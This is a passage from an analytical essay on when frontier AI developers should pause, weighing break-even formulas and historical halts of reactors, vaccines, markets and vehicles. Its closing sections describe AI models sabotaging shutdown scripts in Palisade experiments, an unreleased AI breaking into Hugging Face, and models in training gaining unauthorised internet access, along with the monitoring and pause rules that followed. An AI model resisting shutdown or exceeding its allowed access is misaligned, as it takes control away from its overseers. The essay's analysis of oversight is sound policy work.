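| 4 | 80% | 1.96 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The disadvantage is that the trial takes longer to stop when a drug really is harmful. Researchers therefore often require less evidence to stop a trial because the drug seems harmful than because it seems to work.

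Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee. Its members see which patients are getting the drug and how they are doing, while the company and the treating doctors do not. They can consider what a formula leaves out, such as an unexpected side effect, errors in the data or the results of another trial. The committee usually only makes recommendations. The company often appoints and pays its members, so the committee's independence depends on strict rules about conflicts of interest. An AI developer could similarly have outsiders see the test results before its managers do.

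In the sample framework, a model with a true score of 15 is below the limit of 20, but it has about a 5% chance of failing any one test if random error has a standard deviation of 3. If the developer tested it every week for a year with fresh tasks, the chance of at least one false stop would be about 92%.

Many false stops may be acceptable if disasters are bad enough. With the figures above, one correct stop prevents enough harm to offset about 80 false ones. However, people who have experienced dozens of false stops may start to ignore the rule or get rid of it.

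### Displacement to less careful developers

Anthropic and other critics of unilateral pauses argue that halted work will move elsewhere. This argument holds only if some capable developers don't pause, take over the halted work, and are less careful than those who paused.

Suppose a pause would avert half the harm if nobody took over the work, but rivals take over 60% of it, and the work is k times as dangerous in their hands. Then

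r = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × k)

If the rivals are equally careful, k is 1 and r is 0.2, as in the earlier example. If the work is twice as dangerous when they do it, r is −0.1. The pause then increases the expected harm, so it can't be justified at any value of p. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move the work to the military, where it may be less open and the safety research less competent.

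A pause shorter than the developer's lead should displace much less frontier work. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Bostrom considers a pause within the developer's lead relatively attractive, partly because it ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. This reply therefore supports pauses of weeks or months but not of several years.

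For longer pauses, campaigners propose a treaty. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* accepts that a pause in one country could fail. It argues that governments could detect secret projects by tracking sales of AI chips and punish treaty violations with sanctions or, in extreme cases, military force. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to the computing power needed for dangerous training runs. Such measures might greatly reduce displacement, but a reviewer would have to add to C the expected harm from enforcement, including any risk of war.

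### Overhang

According to the overhang argument, chips and ideas might keep improving even if every developer stopped training. Developers could use all the improvements at once when the pause ended, and AI might advance so abruptly that researchers had little time to study each stage. PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose, who argued in 2023 that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years during a pause, making AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years.

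At that rate, the gain would be about 15% after six months and 32% after a year, so these figures are mainly an argument against long pauses. But companies also keep buying more chips, and in Gan's model a developer's total computing power doubles every six months.

A 2024 reply, *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, identifies three assumptions behind the argument: that critics of a pause know roughly how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous, that progress would catch up fully after the pause, and that research on stronger models teaches much more about safety than research on weaker ones. The reply mainly disputes the second, because a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the missing work would also have to happen in sequence, so developers couldn't do it all at once. According to the reply,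 researchers would lose much time with powerful models only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

This reply is more convincing for long pauses than for short ones. If investors expected a pause to end in three months, they would probably keep building data centres. The overhang from such a short pause would be small, though, so the worst case may be a pause of a year or two that everyone expects to end on time.

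A pause still helps in Gan's model, which includes an overhang. A 12-month pause that moves research computing to safety work leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe if the developer then resumes with its full share of research computing. If a similar pause starts six weeks earlier and the developer returns only to its old pace, the chance is 15%. But Gan assumes that the danger of building a stronger model depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast, which leaves out the critics' main worry. A pause rule could address that worry by limiting the pace after a restart. In the model, a developer that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computing power to follow its original path, instead of the half it would otherwise need.

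### Delayed benefits

Bostrom argues against long delays because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might save many of them. He assumes that it would cure ageing and most diseases if it went well, and he counts only people already alive.

In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it now increases life expectancy if x, the chance that it kills everyone, satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for risks up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

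Waiting is also an option, because safety research may lower the risk. Bostrom calculates the best delay as

t = (1/g) × ln[x × (m₀ + g) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where x is the risk of launching now, g is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

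| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). This reading is partly fair, since Bostrom wants developers to reach the necessary capability quickly. But Bostrom also recommends a short pause once they reach it, and his model supports delays of months or years over a wide range of risks.

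The argument is most open to challenge on its moral premise, that only people alive now count. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse and longer delays are easier to justify. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote its calculations as vague support for going faster. A reply defended the narrow moral stance as one part of a more complex view. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. He also acknowledges that much longer delays could make sense if effective anti-ageing treatments were likely to arrive without superintelligence.

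A reviewer can put the deaths into the break-even formula. About 31 million people die in six months, or 0.4% of the world's population. If H is 1,000 for the death of everyone, C is about 4, and the break-even probability is about 0.8% when r is 0.5. This assumes that superintelligence would have saved all 31 million, so the true value of C is probably lower.

A pause would also delay cures less if rivals carried on, because their AI could produce them. A critic of pauses therefore can't argue at full strength both that a pause would shift development to rivals and that it would delay cures.

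### A pause that never ends

Some pauses outlast their original purpose. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points out that Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963. But scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. The essay gives a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. This is a personal estimate, and a few chosen examples can't show how often moratoria become permanent.

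The argument depends on two premises. One is that governments will extend a pause by default, because no one can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. The other is that enforcement will get harsher as chips and training methods improve and more people can afford to build dangerous AI. The essay suggests that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

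Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent raises the break-even probability. Suppose that chance is 5% and a permanent pause would do 200 units of harm. This adds 10 units to C, raising it from 6 to 16. If r is 0.5, the break-even probability rises from 1.2% to 3.2%.

PauseAI replies that advocates should say in advance when development may resume. But its own condition is that building "provably safe AI" becomes possible, which could take decades or even centuries, according to the essay. A better safeguard would be for the pause to end automatically unless an independent body renewed it and published its reasons. A developer might then wait for the pause to expire without improving anything, so the body would have to check what the developer had done in the meantime.

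A permanent global pause would also require enforcement that works almost everywhere, while the displacement argument assumes that enforcement fails. Each assumption could be true of a different pause, so a reviewer should ask which pause a critic has in mind.

### The case for pausing

Supporters of a pause argue that some harms would be irreversible. If people permanently lost control of an advanced AI, they couldn't learn from the mistake and try again. This is a reason to use a high value for H, but it doesn't justify a pause for every conceivable hazard. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calls it surprising how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to developers.

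Another argument for a pause is that it gives researchers time for safety work. How much they achieve depends partly on what the developer does during the pause. Gan assumes that safety knowledge would grow 2.16 times as fast as usual if research computing moved into safety, but only half as fast as usual if all the computing power went to customers. A reviewer should therefore check where the computing power goes, because a paused developer might just sell more of its existing product.

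Gan and Bostrom disagree about when a pause would help most. Bostrom favours a late pause, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to speed up their work. In Gan's main scenario, the best time is at the start, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. If safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best start moves to month 9 of 18. Even then, pausing at month 9 cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 points from pausing at once.

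Bostrom and Gan disagree partly about where the danger comes from. In Bostrom's main model, the AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, whereas Gan also counts the risk from having and running it. The AI that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, which supports Gan's assumption that a system can do harm before launch.

Supporters also argue that developers could coordinate. Each developer may prefer that everyone pauses, yet still gain by carrying on while the others stop. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, though they did not ask for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could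 suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

In the displacement example, if coordination cut the share of the work that rivals take over from 60% to 20%, r would rise from −0.1 to 0.3, assuming the work is still twice as dangerous when rivals do it. The pause would then be worthwhile when p is above 2%.

The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk that outside assessors would enforce, such as less than 1% existential risk per company per month. But if three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%.

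### Premises that evidence could settle

Evidence could settle, or at least narrow, several of these disputes.

| Premise | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Rivals take over halted work | Their chip purchases, hiring and customer numbers before and during a pause |
| Rivals are less careful | Independent tests of their safeguards, and their record of incidents |
| Progress quickly catches up after a pause | Capability scores and investment before, during and after a halt |
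| Safety research reduces the danger | How many known failures researchers fix in a month, and whether the fixes work on the next model |
| AI would soon save many lives | How long AI-assisted discoveries take to reach patients |
| Temporary pauses become permanent | A complete list of past moratoria, with and without expiry dates |

Evidence can't settle how much future generations should count. It may also leave a wide range of plausible values for p, since nobody has observed the worst hazards.

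Whether better evidence would change the decision depends on p. With H at 1,000 and C at 6, someone who thinks p is 2% should support a pause only if r is above 0.3, so a good study of displacement could change that person's mind. Someone who thinks p is 10% should support a pause if r is above 0.06, and so might support it even if rivals took over most of the work. Someone who thinks p is 0.1% should oppose a pause even if it would avert all the harm, because C is six times the expected harm.

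## What happened when processes were halted

Governments and companies have halted reactors, vaccinations, share trading and self-driving cars. Researchers have estimated the losses from some of those halts, and investigators have found accidents in which stopping caused the damage. A reviewer can use these findings to check the assumptions behind a pause rule.

### Japan's reactors and deaths from cold

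After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, Japan's reactors closed one after another, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, which raised electricity prices. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) investigated whether the higher prices caused deaths by leading people to heat their homes less.

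The researchers used monthly data from 21 cities between 2007 and 2014 to see whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. They could compare regions because each had one power company, which needed a ministry's permission to raise household prices, so prices jumped at different times and by different amounts. Prices rose by 38% in Tokyo, which had depended on nuclear power for 28% of its electricity, but by only 14% in Okinawa, which had used no nuclear power.

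Households cut their electricity use a month or two after a price rise, particularly in winter, and most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. The researchers estimated that this led to at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. Those cities had 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be over 4,500 if people elsewhere responded in the same way.

Neidell and colleagues compare this with a projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation. An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The published abstract omits that sentence, though the article still makes the comparison.

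The main objection is that this is the wrong comparison for judging the halt, because the accident had already happened and closing other reactors could only prevent future accidents. The figure of 130 also leaves out deaths from the evacuation and its aftermath. Japanese officials have attributed many more deaths to these than to radiation.

The break-even formula gives a better comparison. The halt caused about 1,100 deaths a year, so if another accident would have killed 2,000 people, the halt was worthwhile only if it lowered the yearly chance of one by more than about 55 percentage points. If an accident near a big city would have killed 100,000, the required reduction falls to about 1.1 points. The study of cold deaths doesn't show which accident size is more realistic.

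Researchers disagree more about deaths from heat. The government also ran campaigns to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, especially on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context reported an estimate of 7,710 premature heat-related deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. But *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2017) found that heat-related deaths fell by 5% to 9% after the earthquake in the 15 prefectures that cut electricity use most.

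Their comparison of the years before and after the earthquake can't easily separate the effect of less air conditioning from that of other changes, such as public warnings about heat. He and Tanaka can better isolate the effect of the campaigns by using the regional targets. Still, the conflicting findings are a reason not to add 7,710 deaths a year to the deaths attributed to the halt as though the figure were certain. The government could also have closed the reactors without encouraging elderly people to switch off their air conditioners.

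### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed eight reactors immediately after the Fukushima accident and scheduled the other nine to close by the end of 2022. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the social cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this is the value placed on deaths from air pollution.

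To estimate what would have happened without the nuclear phase-out, the researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly power-plant data. The data covered 2010 to 2019, according to emLab's *Out of phase*, an account by one of the researchers. The model predicted each plant's output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable power, once with the phase-out and once with the reactors still running. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

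Germany's nuclear phase-out may have raised emissions only temporarily. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted mix of other European countries with nuclear power whose earlier emissions resembled Germany's. For about six years after the phase-out began, Germany emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the synthetic version. The gap began to narrow in 2017 and had disappeared by 2023, as renewable power grew faster in Germany.

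This is a good reason not to project €8 billion a year indefinitely, but it doesn't undo the earlier harm, since a wind farm that opened in 2022 couldn't prevent deaths from coal pollution in 2014. Loiacono and colleagues also measured carbon dioxide, not deaths, and for each tonne of carbon dioxide, a coal plant emits much more harmful local pollution than a gas plant.

The two studies also compare the phase-out with different alternatives. Jarvis and his co-authors in effect assume that Germany would have built the same wind farms if it had kept its reactors. If the phase-out encouraged some of that building, they overestimate its cost. The comparison with a synthetic Germany could underestimate the cost, because it credits the phase-out with renewable power that Germany might have built anyway. Imports could also distort this comparison. If a neighbour in the comparison group burned more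 coal to sell electricity to Germany, its own emissions rose, and the gap between it and Germany shrank.

If a major nuclear accident would have cost €500 billion, the phase-out would have to remove a yearly accident risk of 0.6% to 1.6% to break even. Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the policy worthwhile.

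### The vaccine suspensions of 2021

In March 2021 Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain soon followed. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 25 cases of two rare kinds of clot among about 20 million vaccinated people and concluded on 18 March that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Most of the countries resumed using the vaccine within days.

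Faranda and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, simulated the epidemic in France and Italy with and without a pause in vaccination. They estimated that the pause would cause far more deaths than blood clots from the vaccine, even under pessimistic assumptions about side effects. The main objection is that these were rough projections made as events unfolded. The result depends on how fast the virus was spreading and how quickly clinics caught up on missed doses.

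The effect of a halt also depends on who misses a dose. Suppose a halt delays vaccination by a week for a million people, 0.3% of whom would be infected in that week, and the vaccine would prevent 70% of the resulting deaths. If the infection kills 1% of those who catch it, as it might among older people, the delay causes about 21 deaths. If it kills 0.01%, as it might among the young, the delay causes about 0.2. Suppose also that clots from the vaccine kill two people in a million at any age. A country with another vaccine could then protect the young by switching them to it, while still giving the original vaccine to the old. Several countries later restricted the vaccine by age.

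The suspensions may also have damaged trust. In a YouGov poll that March, more than half of respondents in France, Germany and Spain considered the vaccine unsafe. But the poll can't separate the effect of the suspensions from that of the clot reports, which would have alarmed people anyway.

Regulators can learn from a short pause. In April 2021, US regulators recommended suspending Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a similar clotting disorder among more than 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later, after finding more cases and warning doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this kind worse. Regulators could perhaps have issued the same warning without a pause, but the pause made sure that doctors noticed it.

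### China's stock-market circuit breaker

A circuit breaker halts trading when share prices move too far, to give people time to think. China's took effect at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%. Trading stopped, then resumed for about six minutes before ending for the day. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, after less than 15 minutes of trading. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

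Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain how such a rule can itself cause a halt. In their mathematical model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. Nobody can trade once the market closes, so the optimists have to sell shares beforehand to reduce their borrowing. The pessimists then set the price, which falls faster as it nears the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

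For example, a shareholder who needs cash today can sell at 94 or wait for a possible recovery to 96. If the market closes first, being unable to sell will cost her 10, so she should wait only if the chance of closure is below one in six. Each person who sells makes closure more likely, which gives the next person a stronger reason to sell.

The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't prove that the magnet effect caused the falls in January 2016. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency, and Chinese shares kept falling after the rule was removed. The design probably mattered too, since the limit that triggered the short halt was only two percentage points from the one that closed the market. In the United States, where the first two limits are 7% and 13%, prices reached the first on four days in March 2020 but never reached the second.

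An AI developer that expects a halt has a similar incentive. It might rush a model through the testing gate or start a large training run early, before the pause rule takes effect.

### When stopping does the damage

The operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The button drove control rods into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. But the rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. As rods moved down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so the reaction there briefly sped up.

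In a normal state the reactor could tolerate the rise in power that inserting its control rods could cause. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, however, the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods and were running the reactor at low power, where it was unstable. INSAG-7, the 1992 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded that inserting the rods was probably a decisive contributing factor in the accident. It put much more weight on the reactor's design than the group's first report had. Soviet specialists had seen the effect in tests at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know that their emergency shutdown button could increase the power.

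A stop is safe only if it leads to a safe state, a condition in which the stopped process can remain without causing harm. Ending the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor isn't enough to reach one, because the fuel still needs cooling. It keeps producing heat, about 6% of full power at first and still more than 1% an hour later. At Fukushima, the running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but the tsunami then cut off the power to their cooling systems and their fuel melted.

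Self-driving cars have a similar problem. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. It hit her too and stopped, then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is safer than blocking a lane after most minor collisions, but this car was already in the safest state available and left that state to follow a safety procedure.

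Waymo's cars had the opposite problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Many blocked traffic by stopping at junctions where the lights had failed. According to Waymo, its cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to cross, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the cars had to wait. Dozens of cars waiting across a city can delay ambulances, even if each waits only a minute.

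Whether stopping is safe can therefore depend on where a process stops, who is nearby, and how many others stop at the same time, and a rule that only requires a process to stop doesn't account for any of these factors.

### The point of commitment

Before each take-off, pilots use the aircraft's weight, the runway, the weather and other conditions to calculate V1, the speed above which they will no longer try to stop. If an engine fails below V1, they brake. If it fails above V1, they take off, because they might run out of runway if they braked, and the aircraft can climb on its remaining power. They deal with the failure in the air, then land.

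The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. A plane that can slow by 3 metres per second every second needs about 820 metres to stop from 70 metres per second, and about 1,070 metres from 80. If 900 metres of runway remain, the plane can stop safely from the lower speed but will overrun the runway from the higher one.

V1 is the takeoff speed after which stopping is more dangerous than continuing. Setting it in advance means the crew doesn't have to weigh the options in a couple of seconds. The rule to continue after V1 has an exception for an aircraft that can't fly. In 2017 the captain of an Ameristar charter flight in Michigan stopped after V1 because the plane's nose would not lift. A control surface had jammed, and nobody could have fixed it in the air. The plane ran off the end of the runway, but all 116 people on board survived.

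### The Boeing 737 MAX and the first rotavirus vaccine

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Faulty sensor data had led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the planes three days later, after most other countries had done so.

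The estimate of 15 crashes was less alarming than it sounds now. It assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 planes. If each flew for 30 years, that would mean one crash for every 9,600 years a plane was in service. About 350 planes were in service for the 19 weeks between the two crashes, so the estimate implied only about a 1.3% chance of a second crash in that time. An official who expected a fix within months could have thought the risk small.

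But the MAX had already crashed once, after fewer than 200 plane-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash that early was about 2%. The crash could have been bad luck, and one accident gives little information about the true rate, but it was still a reason to suspect that the estimate relied too much on pilots to recover. Grounding the MAX would also have had different consequences from closing reactors in Germany. Coal plants replaced the reactors, whereas other airliners, with an excellent safety record, would have replaced much of the MAX's flying, so the losses would have been mostly financial.

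RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, shows that the right decision can vary from place to place. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The United States licensed the vaccine in August 1998, and officials suspended its use in July 1999 after reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one case in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

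In the United States, rotavirus killed only a few dozen children a year, because hospitals could replace the fluid that sick children lost. Vaccinating all four million babies born each year would have caused about 400 cases of intussusception, most of them curable with prompt treatment. Even there, the vaccine might have prevented more deaths than it caused. But the withdrawal was defensible, because the margin was small, early estimates of the risk were higher, and keeping the vaccine in use might have made parents lose trust in other vaccines too.

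The balance of benefit and risk was very different in poor countries. Parashar and colleagues estimated in 2003 that rotavirus killed about 440,000 children a year, or roughly one in 300 of those born. Among a million children, a vaccine that prevented half of these deaths would save about 1,700 lives, and it would kill about 100 even if every case of intussusception were fatal. Yet these countries would have found it hard to adopt a vaccine that American officials had judged too dangerous for American children. The World Health Organization did not recommend rotavirus vaccines for all countries until 2009.

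The withdrawal may not have caused all of this delay. New vaccines often took a decade or more to reach poor countries, and RotaShield might have been too expensive for them. But even if the withdrawal delayed vaccination by only one year, and only a tenth of the world's children would have received the vaccine that year, about 22,000 more children died as a result.

### Four questions about a stop command

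STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding hazards in complicated systems. An analyst lists the commands that people or machines can give and asks how each could cause harm. Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lists four possible sources of harm: not giving the command, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and keeping it in force for too long or too short a time.

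The table applies these questions to the earlier cases and to the sample framework's pause rule.

| Could it cause harm to... | Earlier case | Sample framework |
|---|---|---|
| not give the stop command? | The 737 MAX flew on after its first crash | A dangerous model scores 19, or employees keep using a model that has failed |
| give it? | Chernobyl's control rods briefly increased the reaction | The stop also halts work on safeguards |
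| give it too early or too late? | A plane brakes above V1 | The test comes after training, when someone may already have stolen the weights |
| keep it in force for too long or too short a time? | Children in poor countries waited years for a rotavirus vaccine | The pause has no time limit, but can end before anyone installs the safeguards |

The pause rule stops training, but a finished model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The rule should therefore also stop use inside the company, except for the tests needed to find out what is wrong.

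That exception also helps with the second question. A rule that forbids all training makes it impossible to fix a model that needs further training. The developer could allow training that makes the model safer, though it would then have an incentive to describe ordinary training as safety training. Someone outside the team that wants to release the model should approve each run.

The framework tests a model only before release. Testing during training as well would let the developer stop earlier but would cause more false alarms. The developer also needs to identify the points at which it becomes committed. The clearest is when it publishes the weights, so the final check has to come before that, with enough time to act on the result.

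To set how long a pause lasts, the rule could require that safeguards be installed and tested before a restart, and that somebody who can end the pause review it every 30 days.

A flag from the detector is also a stop command, because the company closes flagged accounts. If a hospital's poison centre uses the model to look up antidotes, closing its account at night could harm a patient. Restricting the account but still allowing basic medical questions might be safer than closing it, although a real poisoner would also keep that access.

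### How far the cases carry over to AI

A training run is much easier to stop than a reactor. The developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the state of its training, and then switches off the chips. Nothing overheats, and training can resume from the same point. The main danger is that someone steals the checkpoint. Chernobyl is therefore a poor reason to fear that halting a training run will cause an accident.

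An AI system in use is more like Waymo's cars, because thousands of copies can run the same software, stop for the same reason and ask for human help at once. Suppose a monitor pauses 10,000 AI agents, each needs five minutes of a person's attention, and 20 people are on duty. They will need about 42 hours of continuous work to clear the queue. An agent may also stop halfway through a job, for example after deleting an old customer database but before finishing the new one. For such jobs the developer needs something like V1, a step after which the agent should finish or reverse its work before stopping. As with V1, the rule needs an exception, because an agent attacking another company's computers should stop immediately, even partway through a job.

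Unlike a reactor or an aircraft, an AI model may try to avoid being stopped. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported in 2025 that some models had sabotaged a shutdown script in experiments so that they could finish their tasks. These artificial tests don't show how often a model would resist in ordinary use. But a reviewer shouldn't assume that a stop command will work just because the system has received it, and the switch needs to be somewhere the model can't access.

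The figures from Japan and Germany can't be applied to AI. They measure what happened when people paid more for heating or burned more coal, and nobody knows the equivalent effects of halting an AI model. A reviewer can still ask what customers would use instead of a halted model. They might go back to an older version, move to a less careful rival or do the work themselves, and the harm from the halt will differ greatly between these cases. Aviation regulators also have millions of flights to learn from, whereas AI developers have halted few systems and published little about the results.

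Developers could produce some of the missing evidence through drills. They could stop a small random share of their agents at unpredictable moments, then record how many jobs ended in a broken state, how long the restart took and what customers did in the meantime. The drills should begin with copies of real tasks, because a drill on live hospital systems could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

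## How AI developers have used pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026 after their models took unauthorised actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pause as the first time the company had stopped any part of AI development over safety concerns. Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from the two companies.

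Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | A model in training gained limited internet access | Three incidents involving unauthorised actions |
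| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many Astra workloads | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities, some in-house tests, and higher-risk training environments |
| What went on | Smaller runs, and Astra work that met new security rules | Tests of containment | Training in lower-risk environments |
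| Length | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days | Several weeks for the training environments |

### OpenAI's two-week pause

The first pause came right after the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

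The second trigger was OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that same day but did not give its dates. Its later post *Path to Astra* says the hold on the largest run ended on 28 August.

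Fortune says OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that its framework committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI says only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The difference matters for a compliance audit. If Astra had definitely reached the Critical level, any further Astra training is hard to reconcile with the framework's instruction to halt development, unless OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards. If Astra had only possibly reached it, OpenAI stopped more than the framework clearly required.

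Before restarting, each paused Astra workload had to move to an environment that met the new security standard, which is a fairly concrete condition. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended. It did not say how much, so outsiders can't check whether it had enough on 28 August.

OpenAI's new monitoring includes a small pause rule. When the system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

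### The 11-day pause

In September a research model gained internet access that OpenAI had not meant it to have, and the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. News reports give different dates. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November account, gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, and the earlier one is probably a typo that left out the zero. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also gives 20 September.

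OpenAI tested its containment and repaired the weaknesses it found before it resumed frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). According to the same article, METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses, which they had reported after a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI now trains and evaluates frontier models in offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

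The September incident happened 23 days after the hold on the largest run ended. OpenAI had spent the August pause strengthening and testing its research environments, and evidently missed something. The pause may still have prevented worse incidents, but the condition for ending it was not strict enough to achieve what OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI set the conditions for both restarts, gathered the evidence and made the decisions. It has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Others will check whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's own alignment tests have gaps. This is a considerable improvement, but access alone doesn't let an evaluator block a restart.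 A reviewer should ask whether OpenAI could restart a run over METR's objections, and whether METR could make those objections public.

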